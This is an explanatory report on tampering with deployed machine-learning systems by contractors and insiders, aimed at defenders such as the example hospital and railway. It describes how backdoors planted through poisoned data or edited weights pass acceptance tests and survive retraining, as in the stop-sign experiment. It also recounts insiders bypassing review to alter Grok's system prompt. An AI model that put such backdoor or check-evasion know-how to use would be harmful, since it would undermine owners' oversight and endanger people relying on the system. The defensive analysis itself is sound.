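# Contractor and supplier tampering with machine-learning systems during upgrades, maintenance and retirement

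## What can change in a deployed machine-learning system, and who changes it

A machine-learning system is a computer system whose behaviour comes largely from patterns in data rather than from instructions that a programmer wrote. It keeps changing after its owner has accepted it and put it into use, as engineers retrain it on newer data, patch its software, repair its hardware and eventually take it out of service. Outside suppliers and contractors do much of this work. A supplier is an organisation that provides the owner with a part or a service, and a contractor is a person or firm that the owner pays to work on the system but does not employ. Both need access to do their jobs, and a dishonest one, or an intruder with an honest one's password, can use that access to change what the system does.

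An ordinary service call can change several parts of a machine-learning system. In a hypothetical case, a railway operator uses a model, the trained part of the system that turns an input into an answer, to find cracked rails in photographs from cameras on its trains. The model has missed several cracks since the operator fitted new cameras, and the computer that runs it keeps crashing. A maintenance firm sends a technician for the day. To fix the missed cracks, the technician adds photographs from the new cameras to the training set, corrects some labels, retrains the model and replaces the old model file with the new one. To stop the crashes, the technician updates a software library and the firmware on a processor card, and when that fails, replaces the card.

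All of that is legitimate work. With the same access, the technician could have mislabelled a few hundred photographs, installed a different model, raised the score above which the system reports a crack, or edited the program that crops each photograph before the model sees it. The technician could also have changed the test photographs that the operator uses to judge the repair. After the visit, the operator has a computer that no longer crashes and a test score slightly better than last month's, but the operator could have seen the same results if the technician had tampered with the system.

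### The parts of the system

A component is any part of a machine-learning system that someone can replace or edit separately. The technician handled nearly all of the system's components.

| Component | What it does | Who commonly changes it after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Supplies the examples from which the model learns | Data vendors, labelling firms, the owner's staff |
| Weights | The numbers, set by training, that determine what a model does | The model's supplier, or a contractor who retrains it |
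| Adapter | A small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without retraining the whole | Consultants who fit a general model to one customer |
| Surrounding code | Prepares the inputs, passes them to the model and acts on the answers | Software integrators |
| Settings | Fix thresholds, permissions and, in a language model, its standing instructions | Administrators and support staff |
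| Libraries | Provide ready-made software for training and running models | Outside developers, through updates |
| Firmware | Starts and controls a device from inside it | Hardware makers and repair technicians |
| Accelerator chips | Do the model's arithmetic fast enough to be useful | Hardware makers, repair firms, data-centre operators |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, also includes the processes for training, testing and deploying a model among a system's components. A visiting contractor or supplier can edit a test procedure like any other file.

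### The phases of a system's life

A life-cycle phase is a stretch of a system's life with its own work and its own people. In ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), the vocabulary standard with the number 22989, the two international standards bodies divide the life of an AI system into eight stages:

1. Inception, when the owner decides what the system is for and whether to build it.
2. Design and development, which includes training.
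3. Verification and validation, when testers check the system against its requirements.
4. Deployment.
5. Operation and monitoring.
6. Continuous validation, which means testing the model again while it is in use.
7. Re-evaluation, when the owner asks whether the system still meets its purpose.
8. Retirement.

The companion standard, ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), allows the numbered stages to repeat. Re-evaluation can send a system back through development and deployment many times, for bug fixes and updates. Separate organisations can own and manage any of the stages. A system in its fifth year of service may therefore have gone through development a dozen times since its owner first tested it thoroughly, with different people doing the work each time.

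An upgrade replaces or extends a component, such as a model or chip, so that the system can do something new or perform better. Maintenance uses patches, repairs and retraining to keep the system performing the functions for which its owner accepted it. Decommissioning permanently removes all or part of the system from service. The data life-cycle standard ISO/IEC 8183 (2023) lists data decommissioning and system decommissioning as separate stages, which is sensible because training data can outlast the model trained on it.

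The line between upgrades and maintenance is blurred. ISO/IEC 5338 puts retraining partly under maintenance, and routine retraining can change every weight in the model. An owner who inspects upgrades closely but approves maintenance without inspection can therefore miss changes to the whole model.

### Backdoors, triggers and the stop-sign experiment

An adversarial change is a deliberate alteration to any part of a system that makes it serve someone other than its owner. It can be as simple as raising the railway's threshold for reporting a crack. Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. One way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data, but anyone who can write to the weights can also plant one by changing them directly.

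*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the standard early demonstration of tampering by an outside trainer. Training a neural network took weeks on many processors, so customers sent the job to a cloud provider or downloaded a model that someone else had trained. In the paper's set-up, the customer specifies the network, receives the weights and tests them on a private set of examples, accepting the model only if its accuracy reaches a target. The dishonest trainer has to pass that test without seeing the examples, and also wants the model to answer differently from an honest one whenever an input carries a trigger. The customer's test does not check for this second property, because the customer's examples do not contain the trigger.

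Gu and colleagues backdoored detectors for American road signs, using a dataset of 8,612 images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. A detector trained without a backdoor averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean images. The three backdoored detectors averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, and each labelled more than 90% of the stop signs bearing its trigger as speed-limit signs. The team then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

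The averages hide a large drop in the bomb version's accuracy on one class of sign. It scored 76.3% on clean speed-limit signs, against 88.3% for the detector without a backdoor, so a customer who checked each class separately might well have rejected it. The flower version lost under four points on the same class and did slightly better than the detector without a backdoor on the other two, so the same check would probably have missed it.

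Retraining did not remove the backdoor either. The team took a backdoored American detector and retrained its final layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting customer might. The retrained detector scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for a detector retrained the same way from a model without the backdoor. With the trigger present, it scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other detector. When the team amplified the neurons that respond to the trigger twentyfold before retraining, the triggered score fell to 45.1%, but the clean score also fell, to 68.3%. The 25% loss of accuracy in the paper's abstract refers to this amplified version; the backdoor had a weaker effect without amplification. These were small image networks, so the percentages should not be applied to other models, but other models can also pass their owners' tests and then misbehave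 when a trigger is present.

### Alteration, theft and accident

Security specialists distinguish integrity (whether anyone has altered the system) from confidentiality (whether anyone has stolen or read it). The two need different defences. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original working as before. Someone can replace the weights without taking anything out of the building, so controls on outgoing files will not detect the change. A contractor who retrains a model must be able to write to it, however tightly the owner guards against copying.

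Banerjee, who works on compute policy at the research institute IAPS, argues in an essay that integrity has had too little attention, since the research organisation RAND has published a thorough framework for keeping weights secret but no equivalent exists for keeping them unaltered. Banerjee divides attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and subversion, which plants specific malicious behaviour. Sabotage tends to show up in performance figures, but a backdoor, a form of subversion, can stay dormant throughout testing and so is harder to catch for anyone who has to sign off a contractor's work.

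Systems can also go wrong without an attacker. A labelling firm can misread its instructions, a programmer can introduce a bug, and conditions can change after the model is trained. ISO/IEC 5338 distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs become different from the training data, from concept drift, in which the right answer itself changes. The railway's new cameras cause data drift. Vassilev and colleagues exclude ordinary design and implementation flaws from their catalogue of attacks.

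In principle, intent distinguishes an attack from a mistake, but no test measures intent. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the New Zealand cyber security centre's edition of their joint guidance, agencies from eight countries recommend testing a model's performance at the start and periodically afterwards, and treating a deviation from the expected result as a possible sign of either poisoning or drift. They add that the comparison is worthless if someone has also tampered with the reference data. By the time an owner notices a fault, it may be impossible to tell whether it came from an attack or a mistake somewhere in the supply chain. The owner can usually establish whether a component changed, when, and whether anyone authorised the change. Those are better questions to start from than motive, and an unexplained change warrants the same containment whoever made it.

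### Why weights are harder to inspect than code

A reviewer can read source code, and each line has a definite effect. When a contractor submits a patch, standard tools show which lines differ from the previous version, though the reviewer may still miss something.

A model's weights are a long list of numbers, millions in older image networks and often billions in current language models. The model's behaviour depends on all of them together, so a reviewer cannot check a single number against a specification. Comparing versions helps little, because honest retraining also changes numbers throughout the file. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can show that the file has changed but not whether the new contents are good, and a legitimate update also changes the hash.

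Researchers can sometimes find a backdoor inside a network. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in their road-sign detector that became active only when the trigger was present. They had chosen the trigger themselves, so they could compare the network's activity on images with and without it. An owner who suspects a contractor has no images with the trigger and so cannot make this comparison.

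Banerjee points out that crude edits, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise to them, leave obvious traces. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, along with its error at each point, so a sudden jump stands out. Banerjee concedes that busy developers may not check. A customer who bought a finished model often lacks the records needed to make the comparison.

### Outsourcing and the idea of a supply chain

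Few organisations can avoid the difficulty of checking weights by training their own models. Computing power was the obstacle in 2017, and preparing data is another. *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain* (Herpig, 2020) cites a 2016 survey in which data scientists spent 80% of their time preparing data. Buying data safely is also hard, because contracts and acceptance criteria for datasets are very difficult to formalise (ISO/IEC 5338). Expertise is scarce too, so an owner with no machine-learning staff may hire one outside firm to train a model and another to adjust it afterwards.

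Herpig, writing for a Berlin think tank, extended the concern in *BadNets* about a dishonest trainer to everything needed to develop a model: data, training, platforms and services, and hardware. The study distinguishes untargeted attacks, such as poisoning a public dataset that anyone might download, from targeted ones, which need access to a particular developer's or provider's systems. Contractors matter most for targeted attacks because they already have that access. Herpig considered a trained model especially exposed when outside experts adjust it, since they learn the model in detail and can alter its parameters while everything else works as intended.

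Herpig's study ends the supply chain before deployment, except for models that keep learning from live data. That boundary does not hold for a system in service because, as Herpig explains, correcting a manipulated model can mean repeating one or many stages of the chain with new data. The faulty model stays live and vulnerable until its replacement is ready.

Herpig was less worried about someone swapping a finished model in storage for a near-identical one with a backdoor. He thought this unlikely because it would take great resources and a hash check would expose it. But a hash check only helps if someone runs it. When Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular public collection of trained models, they found one model whose published hash did not match the file on offer. The mismatch was probably a clerical error, but none of the model's 24 user comments mentioned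 it. Another 22 entries had no hash at all.

In 2022 the US counterintelligence centre, part of ODNI, the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies, published a short paper on machine-learning supply chains. The paper rests on three ideas: machine-learning systems learn their behaviour, while other software has it programmed in; data is a critical part of the supply chain; and outsourcing plays an outsized role. It contains no experiment and no case of a supplier caught tampering. But it advises customers to assess how likely a service provider is to exploit its access at any phase of deployment, and to find out who has handled a model and its data.

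The eight-nation guidance of March 2026 is the most widely endorsed treatment so far. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued the first version alone in October 2025. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States then joined a revision. According to the list of changes in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the new material includes quarantining and testing outside data and testing model performance. The guidance gives little detail on how often attacks happen. It reports that adversaries are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims, but does not name them.

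NCSC-NZ and its partners divide the supply chain into data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. The first four are things an owner can list and check, while the fifth consists of other organisations, whose services range from hosting a customer's data to building and running the entire system. The agencies warn that using these services can make it unclear who is responsible for which part of security. The railway's maintenance firm belongs in the fifth category, and its technician worked on items from each of the other four in a single day.

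## Going through the life cycle phase by phase to find entry points

The railway technician's visit lasted a day, and an investigator could reconstruct most of it afterwards. But a system that stays in service for years receives many such visits from different people, and its owner cannot watch them all equally closely. The owner therefore needs to find the entry points, which are the places and times at which someone can alter a component without an independent check. To find them, the owner goes through the system's life one phase at a time and asks who can change each component, by what route, and who would notice.

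Military engineers were already looking for entry points phase by phase before machine learning became a large part of the problem. In *Supply Chain Attack Framework and Attack Patterns*, Miller (2013) compiled 41 patterns of malicious insertion for the US Defense Department. Each entry lists the targeted phase, the point in the supply chain, what the attacker does and how, and eight other attributes. The catalogue covers both the original purchase and maintenance, including parts depots and software support offices. Its categories are hardware, software, firmware and system information, so the owner of a machine-learning system has to add training data and weights.

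### The hospital example

The hospital in this example and all its figures are invented. The hospital uses a model to sort chest X-rays so that radiologists look first at those of patients whose lungs may have collapsed. The model runs on two identical servers, one of them on standby. The hospital first ran an acceptance test, which a component must pass before its owner starts to use it. The test used 2,000 old X-rays that the supplier had never seen.

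The model has been in service for five years. In that time, a maintenance firm has retrained it 20 times, once every three months, and patched its software libraries 60 times, once a month. The server maker has issued 10 firmware updates, and a repair firm has replaced three accelerator cards. In total, the hospital has accepted 93 changes after a single acceptance test.

### The procedure

1. List the phases of the system's life, including those still to come, such as retirement.
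2. For each phase, list the components that change.
3. For each component, list everyone who can write to it and the route each of them uses.
4. For each route, record which independent check follows a change and what trace the change leaves.
5. Mark every route without an independent check as an entry point.
6. Rank the entry points by reach, by privilege and by the chance that someone would notice a change.

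The phases can be the eight ISO/IEC stages or a shorter list that includes maintenance and retirement. An AI bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets, software and other parts in a system, is a good starting list of components. The owner should add the tools that build and test the system. Miller includes altered compilers because a compiler turns source code into programs a computer can run, and tampering with it can alter all of them. The hospital's equivalents are the retraining script and the test images.

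The third step takes the most work because the list has to reflect who actually has access, whatever their job titles. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of adversary by what each can reach. A member of the public can reach only the interface, and a collaborator also has some inside information. An insider can reach everything, while a supply-chain attacker can reach the libraries and build settings. The hospital's maintenance firm is an outside company, but its remote login gives it nearly as much access as an insider.

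Monitoring tools also belong on the list of entry points. In *Enhancing Cybersecurity and Cyber Resiliency of Weapon Systems*, Snyder and Heitzenrater (2024) found that US Air Force units had largely devised their own ways to monitor their weapon systems, and warned that a monitoring tool can give an attacker a way in. They recommend that the office responsible for a weapon system supply approved tools and approve every change to the system's configuration. A hospital that did the same would have fewer entry points to list.

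Each route needs its own row, even when two routes lead to the same component. The Pentagon's systems-engineering office, DASD(SE), defined an attack as a particular combination of what the attacker does and how. Separating the routes is useful because a check usually blocks one and leaves others open. The hospital's servers, for example, refuse firmware without the maker's digital signature, a cryptographic mark showing that a key holder approved the file and nobody has changed it since. This stops a repair technician from installing altered firmware from a memory stick, but not a dishonest employee of the maker who can sign files.

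### What counts as an independent check

A check is independent only if the person who made the change does not run the check and cannot switch it off. It must also be able to detect that kind of change. The maintenance firm sends the hospital an accuracy score after each retraining, but this is not an independent check because the firm calculates the score itself.

A vulnerability scan is independent of the firm but cannot reveal a change to the model's weights. Scanners compare the versions of installed software with lists of publicly known flaws, each identified by a CVE number. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, pointed out that this system handled programming errors in machine-learning libraries but not flaws in the models themselves. A clean scan therefore gives the hospital no information about its model.

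Traces need a separate column because they help only when someone has a reason to look at them. The hospital should also record who holds each trace, because a log on the contractor's own computer may be gone by the time anyone asks for it.

Part of the hospital's finished table looks like this:

| Phase | Component | Who can write to it, and how | Independent check | Trace | Entry point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
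| Deployment | Original model file | Supplier, by download | Hospital's acceptance test | Test report, file hash | For backdoors only |
| Maintenance | Labels on new training images | Labelling firm working for the maintenance firm, through an upload page | None | Log held by the labelling firm | Yes |
| Maintenance | Retrained weights | Maintenance firm, by remote login | None | File date, the firm's own report | Yes |
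| Maintenance | Alert threshold | Maintenance firm and hospital administrators, through a settings page | None | Current value, with no history | Yes |
| Maintenance | Software libraries | Outside developers, through updates that the maintenance firm installs | Scan for known flaws, which would miss new hostile code | Installation log | Yes |
| Maintenance | Server firmware | Repair technician, from a memory stick | Server refuses unsigned files | Server's event log | No |
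| Maintenance | Server firmware | Server maker, through a signed update | None | Version number | Yes |
| Maintenance | Accelerator card | Repair technician, by hand | Hospital engineer checks the serial number but not the card's contents | Repair invoice | Yes |
| Retirement | Training set for the next system | Maintenance firm, by file transfer | None | Transfer receipt | Yes |

The acceptance test in the top row would catch a model that had become worse overall. It would probably miss a backdoor, as the customer's test did in the stop-sign experiment, so the row remains an entry point for backdoors.

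### Ranking the entry points

The hospital gives each entry point one to three points each for reach, privilege and concealment. Reach is how much of the system's work a change would affect, and privilege is what else the same access would let someone do. Concealment is how likely the effects are to go unnoticed in ordinary work, where three means that routine work would probably never reveal the change.

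| Entry point | Reach | Privilege | Concealment | Total | Occasions in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware signed by the server maker | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Retrained weights | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 20 |
| Accelerator card | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Labels on new training images | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 20 |
| Software libraries | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 60 |
| Alert threshold | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Any day |

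A replacement card gets two points for reach because it affects one server. The labelling firm gets one point for privilege because its upload page gives no access to other systems. Retrained weights have the same total as the card but rank above it because the maintenance firm has had 20 chances to alter them.

Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020) also use a weighted sum in *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, but they score an organisation's protections instead of an attacker's opportunities. They chose a simple method because methods that compare every pair of options would be too demanding for the person filling in the form. The scores are still judgements, so it helps to have several people give them. *SecMLOps* (2026) describes a procedure in which a security engineer judges how likely each threat is, a system architect judges its effect on the system, and an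 operations engineer estimates the consequences for daily work.

The hospital does not have to fix its entry points in rank order. It can do little about a server maker's signing staff, but it could repeat its acceptance test after each retraining with a few hours' work.

### The chance of a hostile change over five years

Small chances add up over 93 changes. Suppose that each change has the same chance, *q*, of being hostile, and that the changes are independent, so that knowing about one gives no information about the others. The chance that a single change is honest is 1 − *q*. The chance that all 93 are honest is (1 − *q*)^93, so the chance of at least one hostile change is:

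1 − (1 − *q*)^93

If *q* is 0.1%, the five-year figure is 8.9%, or about one in eleven. A check that catches 80% of hostile changes lowers *q* to 0.02% and the five-year figure to 1.8%. If the hospital checks only the 60 library patches, the figure is 4.4%, because the other 33 changes keep their original risk.

The 0.1% is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. The five-year chance is 61% if *q* is 1%, and 0.9% if *q* is 0.01%. The formula is more useful for comparing protections than for predicting an attack. It also leaves out anything that happens outside the 93 planned changes. For example, the maintenance firm can alter the alert threshold on any day of the five years, and the hospital would have found this route only by making the table.

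### When one contractor makes most of the changes

The assumption of independence is doubtful here, because the maintenance firm made 80 of the 93 changes. All 80 should be free of tampering if the firm is honest and nobody has broken into its systems, but many may have been tampered with if an intruder controls those systems.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the firm is dishonest or under an intruder's control throughout the five years, and that in this case one in ten of its changes is hostile. The average chance per change is still 0.1%. But assuming the changes are independent overstates the chance of at least one hostile change among the firm's 80, giving 7.7% instead of about 1.0%. It also understates the extent of any tampering, because the hospital should expect about eight hostile changes when tampering happens, instead of one.

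Assuming that changes are independent also makes the check look better than it is. If they are independent, a check that catches 80% of hostile changes cuts the risk from the firm's work from 7.7% to 1.6%. Against an intruder who keeps trying, it cuts the risk only from 1.0% to 0.8%, because one or two of the eight attempts will probably get through. The check reduces the risk much more if the hospital suspends the firm the first time it catches something. An intruder then succeeds only if the first attempt escapes the check, which has a 20% chance, so the overall risk falls to 0.2%. After suspending the firm, the hospital should re-examine everything the firm has already installed.

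These figures are still calculated as if the check failed at random, but a contractor who knows how the hospital tests the model can choose a change that the test cannot detect.

Identical equipment creates a similar problem. Snyder and Heitzenrater observe that a spare protects against breakdowns because two parts rarely break at once, but an attack that works on one part will work on an identical one. The hospital's standby server runs the same firmware and the same model file as the main server, so hostile firmware would affect both. Snyder and Heitzenrater recommend backups that differ in design or configuration, such as a different type of processor for critical control functions.

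### How other threat-analysis methods compare

Security teams have several older ways of looking for weaknesses, and each would show the hospital something that its table does not.

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and branches into the ways of achieving it. If the goal is to make the model miss collapsed lungs, the branches would include mislabelling images, replacing the weights and raising the alert threshold. A branch can require several actions together. If the hospital began testing every retrained model, a contractor who wanted to install a generally worse one would also have to alter the test images. The phase-by-phase table can miss such combinations because it treats each row separately.

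An attack tree is only as complete as its author's list of goals and methods. Snyder and Heitzenrater make a similar objection to fault trees, the safety-engineering version, because modern systems can fail in too many ways to list. With newer methods, engineers define the smaller set of states in which the system should remain and design controls to keep it there. The objection applies less strongly to a table of writers and routes, because an owner can draw up much of it from access records.

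STRIDE, which Microsoft developed, is a list of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The analyst draws a diagram of how data moves through the system and considers all six for every part. Repudiation means that someone can deny having done something. At the hospital, an analyst considering repudiation would notice that the maintenance firm's four technicians share one login, so nobody can prove which of them made a change. This problem isn't visible in the table, which lists the firm as a single writer.

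A data-flow diagram usually shows the system in daily operation, so quarterly retraining appears only if the analyst thinks to draw it. The analyst can fix this by drawing the other phases too. Smith and Ingram (2025) note in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that Mauri and Damiani adapted STRIDE to the AI life cycle in 2022. STRIDE's six categories also overlap. *Enhancing Software Supply Chain Security Through STRIDE-Based Threat Modelling of CI/CD Pipelines* (2025) classes the 2021 attack on the software-testing company Codecov as spoofing. The attacker altered a trusted script and used it to steal secrets, so the attack could equally count as tampering or information disclosure.

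MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attackers' methods against AI systems, with examples from real incidents. The hospital can use it to learn about techniques its staff have never met, such as planting a backdoored model to keep access to a network, but it doesn't show which of the hospital's contractors could use them. Foundjem and colleagues found gaps in ATLAS when they compared it with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and with the research literature. The missing threats included copying a commercial language model by sending it queries and extracting training data that a model had memorised. The team used a language model to read more than 300 articles, so their list may also contain errors.

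*ISADM* (2025) combines STRIDE with ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary computer systems. It applies STRIDE to each component and data flow to find weaknesses, then uses ATT&CK to consider how known attacker groups might exploit them.

#### Guide-word analysis

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. A team of experts goes through a plant part by part and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with properties such as flow. For each combination, they ask what could cause it and what would follow. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to machine learning under the name HILLS. The analysis covers three levels: the whole system, the life cycle of its model, and the model's internal structure.

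Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object detector to find its dock. At the system level, they considered "no action" in the link from the camera and identified an erratic path as the hazard. One remedy was an acoustic guidance system. At the life-cycle level, they identified low accuracy as a result of "wrong label", which checking the labels could prevent. For an attack on data collection, they identified data poisoning as the threat and suggested looking for it by checking the data's provenance, the record of where the data came from and who has handled it. They redefined "less" and "more" to mean amounts of data, and added guide words such as "incomplete" and "perturbed".

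Guide words help analysts notice omissions. The hospital's team might combine "less" with "X-rays from portable scanners". A contractor who left most of those images out of the training set would make the model worse for patients too ill to leave their beds. Every remaining image and label would be genuine, so a search for false data would find nothing. An analyst thinking only about attacks could easily overlook such an omission.

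HILLS has weaknesses as a method for finding tampering by contractors. Qi and colleagues define "perturbed" as a change by an external attacker, which leaves out a contractor with legitimate access unless the team widens the definition. Their life-cycle level includes data collection, labelling, preprocessing, the choice of training settings and deployment, but not maintenance, repair or retirement. They concede that experts choose guide words subjectively, and that hazards can be linked between levels only when the experts use identical words. They also tried to calculate how causes and threats affect one another, but the probabilities in their example are illustrative.

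For contractor tampering, the phase-by-phase table is the best place to start because filling it in requires the owner to name the people and companies with access. The team can then apply guide words to each row and draw attack trees for the highest-ranked entry points.

### How published surveys divide the life cycle

Published surveys agree that attackers can strike during data collection and training, but differ most over what happens after deployment. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) and the European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025) both give maintenance its own stage. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for AI systems that operate a computer on a user's behalf. Only the European standard also has a phase for the end of a system's life.

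| Source | Phases | Maintenance | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breier and colleagues | Data, training, deployment | Absent | Absent |
| Chen and Babar | Problem definition, data management, model construction, deployment, maintenance | Separate | Absent |
| Smith and Ingram | Data curation, model development, deployment, operation and maintenance | Combined with operation | Absent |
| ETSI | Design, development, deployment, maintenance, end of life | Separate | Separate |
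| Foundjem and colleagues | Data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning, alignment, deployment | Absent | Absent |
| Chen and colleagues | Creation, deployment, operation, maintenance | Separate | Absent |

Foundjem and colleagues list 19 stages, including rollback, retraining and decommissioning, then combine them into the five in the table. None of the five is for maintenance or retirement, so a hospital using them as its checklist would have to treat a firmware update in the fourth year as part of deployment.

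The term "life cycle" can also mean something much narrower or broader. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) uses it for loading, running and training a model on one user's machine. In MITRE's *New to CAPEC?*, an introduction to a catalogue of attack patterns, the phases are those of a product's supply chain, starting with design. An owner who borrows a list of phases should therefore check what its author meant by the term.

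Researchers have paid little attention to attacks during maintenance. Of the 51 studies in the three tables of Chen and Babar's survey, 7 concern data management, 17 model construction, 26 deployment and 1 maintenance. The maintenance study examines a backdoor in a model that its owner retrains periodically. Most of the 51 studies are laboratory demonstrations, so the count reflects what researchers chose to study and is weak evidence of what attackers do. The count also depends on how the surveyors sorted the studies, since poisoned data in a retraining set could belong under either data management or maintenance. Maintenance may be more vulnerable than the count implies. Smith and Ingram suggest that because AI libraries change constantly, many of the weaknesses of the development phase return with each update.

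### Where the method falls short

Some components belong to every phase. Foundjem and colleagues put experiment records, monitoring dashboards and audit logs in a separate cross-cutting category. These deserve attention first, because the other rows in the table depend on them. If the maintenance firm's login can edit the hospital's installation log, the trace that the table lists for library updates can't be trusted. The hospital should give each shared component its own row, marked "all phases", and first check who can write to the logs.

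Suppliers have suppliers of their own. The hospital has no contract with the labelling firm and learned of it only by asking the maintenance firm. Miller counts every tier of subcontractor as a possible point of attack, along with the deliveries and data transfers between them, but leaves out systems that don't bear directly on development, such as a shipping department's software. The hospital also has to limit its search. A reasonable rule is to ask each contractor who else can write to the component, and to mark the row as an entry point if the contractor cannot or will not answer.

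An attacker can also plant a change in one phase that takes effect in another. Miller describes inserted "time bombs" that act at a set time or after a particular event. Suppose someone poisoned the data for the hospital's third retraining, and the trigger first appeared in the fifth year, a week after a firmware update. The staff would suspect the firmware. Chen and colleagues avoid this mistake by assigning a problem to the earliest stage at which it entered the system or someone could still have prevented it. To apply their rule, the hospital would need to have kept its old training sets and model versions. It could not assume the 17 later retrainings had removed the backdoor, since the one in the road-sign detector survived retraining.

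The table also goes out of date. ETSI defines threat modelling as something that organisations do during design and development, even though its standard covers systems through to the end of their lives. An owner who followed that definition literally would finish the table before the first of the 93 changes. According to *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, the standard also requires organisations to treat a major update as a significant change to the system and reassess their security measures. That requirement doesn't cover small updates, which made up most of the hospital's changes.

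The hospital makes a change every 20 days on average, so it cannot redo the whole analysis each time. It can add a row to the table whenever a change brings in a new component, route or person with access. Every few months, someone outside the maintenance firm can compare the record of actual changes with the table. A change that fits no existing row means somebody has a way into the system that the table does not include.

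## Limiting what maintenance staff and contractors can change

Most of the entry points in the hospital's table belong to people who need their access. Someone has to retrain the model and replace failed cards, so the hospital cannot close them. It can, however, require at least two people for any change to the model, make each login work only while there is a job to do, and keep a record that the technician cannot edit.

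### Who may be using a technician's login

A malicious insider has a real job and intends harm. A coerced worker gives in to threats or legal pressure. An impersonator gets the job, or gets into the server room, under someone else's name. An account thief logs in remotely as a real technician. A careless worker means well but skips a step. The hospital's login record could look the same in all these cases, but they call for different controls.

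| Who is using the login | Controls that help | Controls that do little |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious insider | Approval by a second person, logs the insider cannot edit, prompt removal of access on departure | Passwords and identity checks |
| Coerced worker | Approval by someone whom the same pressure cannot reach | Background checks made at hiring |
| Impersonator | Identity checks at hiring and before each visit, approval by a second person | Passwords, which the owner issues to the impostor |
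| Thief with a stolen account | Access that expires, a physical security key, approval by a second person | Background checks on the real technician |
| Careless worker | Narrow permissions, approval by a second person | Background and identity checks |

Approval by a second person helps in every row, so its weaknesses matter more than those of any other control.

### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for having "maliciously interfered" with AI training (Fortune, 2024). By late November it had sued the former intern in a Beijing court. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance alleged that the intern had tampered with a project's code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. The company sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in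 expenses and a public apology. Suing an intern for so much is unusual in China, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million* reports that ByteDance denied rumours on Chinese social media that the damage involved millions of dollars and thousands of processors. The company said that the tampering had disrupted a research project in one team but had not affected its official projects or other business. The South China Morning Post reported that the court accepted the case, but no ruling or settlement seems to have become public. The intern's dismissal is certain, but the account of what the intern did is still only ByteDance's claim in a lawsuit.

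If that account is right, this was sabotage, which is easier to notice than a backdoor, yet it still happened in two separate months before the dismissal. The intern's professional standing would have given little warning. Xu (2024) reported in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance* that a paper the former intern co-wrote won an award that December from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

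An insider may not need to alter a model's training to change its behaviour. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, follows a system prompt, which is a set of instructions it receives with each user's question. In February 2025, users noticed a new line in the prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line because they thought it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). xAI removed it after users pointed it out.

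In May 2025 Grok began answering questions on many subjects with false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans. According to VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and had circumvented the company's review process. xAI did not name the person or explain how they bypassed the review, and nobody outside the company has established a motive.

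xAI had a review process in May, but an employee could install a new prompt without going through it. The owner can prevent this by configuring the server to reject any prompt that a second person has not approved. xAI promised additional checks on its employees and began publishing Grok's prompts so that the public could review every change, according to Newsday. Publication helps outsiders notice a change, although a published file does not prove that the running system uses the same text.

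Both changes to Grok came to light because members of the public could see the prompt or the strange answers, but they can't see the hospital's alert threshold or its effects. If someone raised the threshold, radiologists would see a slightly shorter list of urgent X-rays, much like the list in a quiet week.

### The controls, as NIST lists them

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a widely used checklist for this work. The hospital needs its controls on maintenance (MA) and personnel (PS), plus two more from the families on access (AC) and audit records (AU).

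| Control | Requirement, in brief | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
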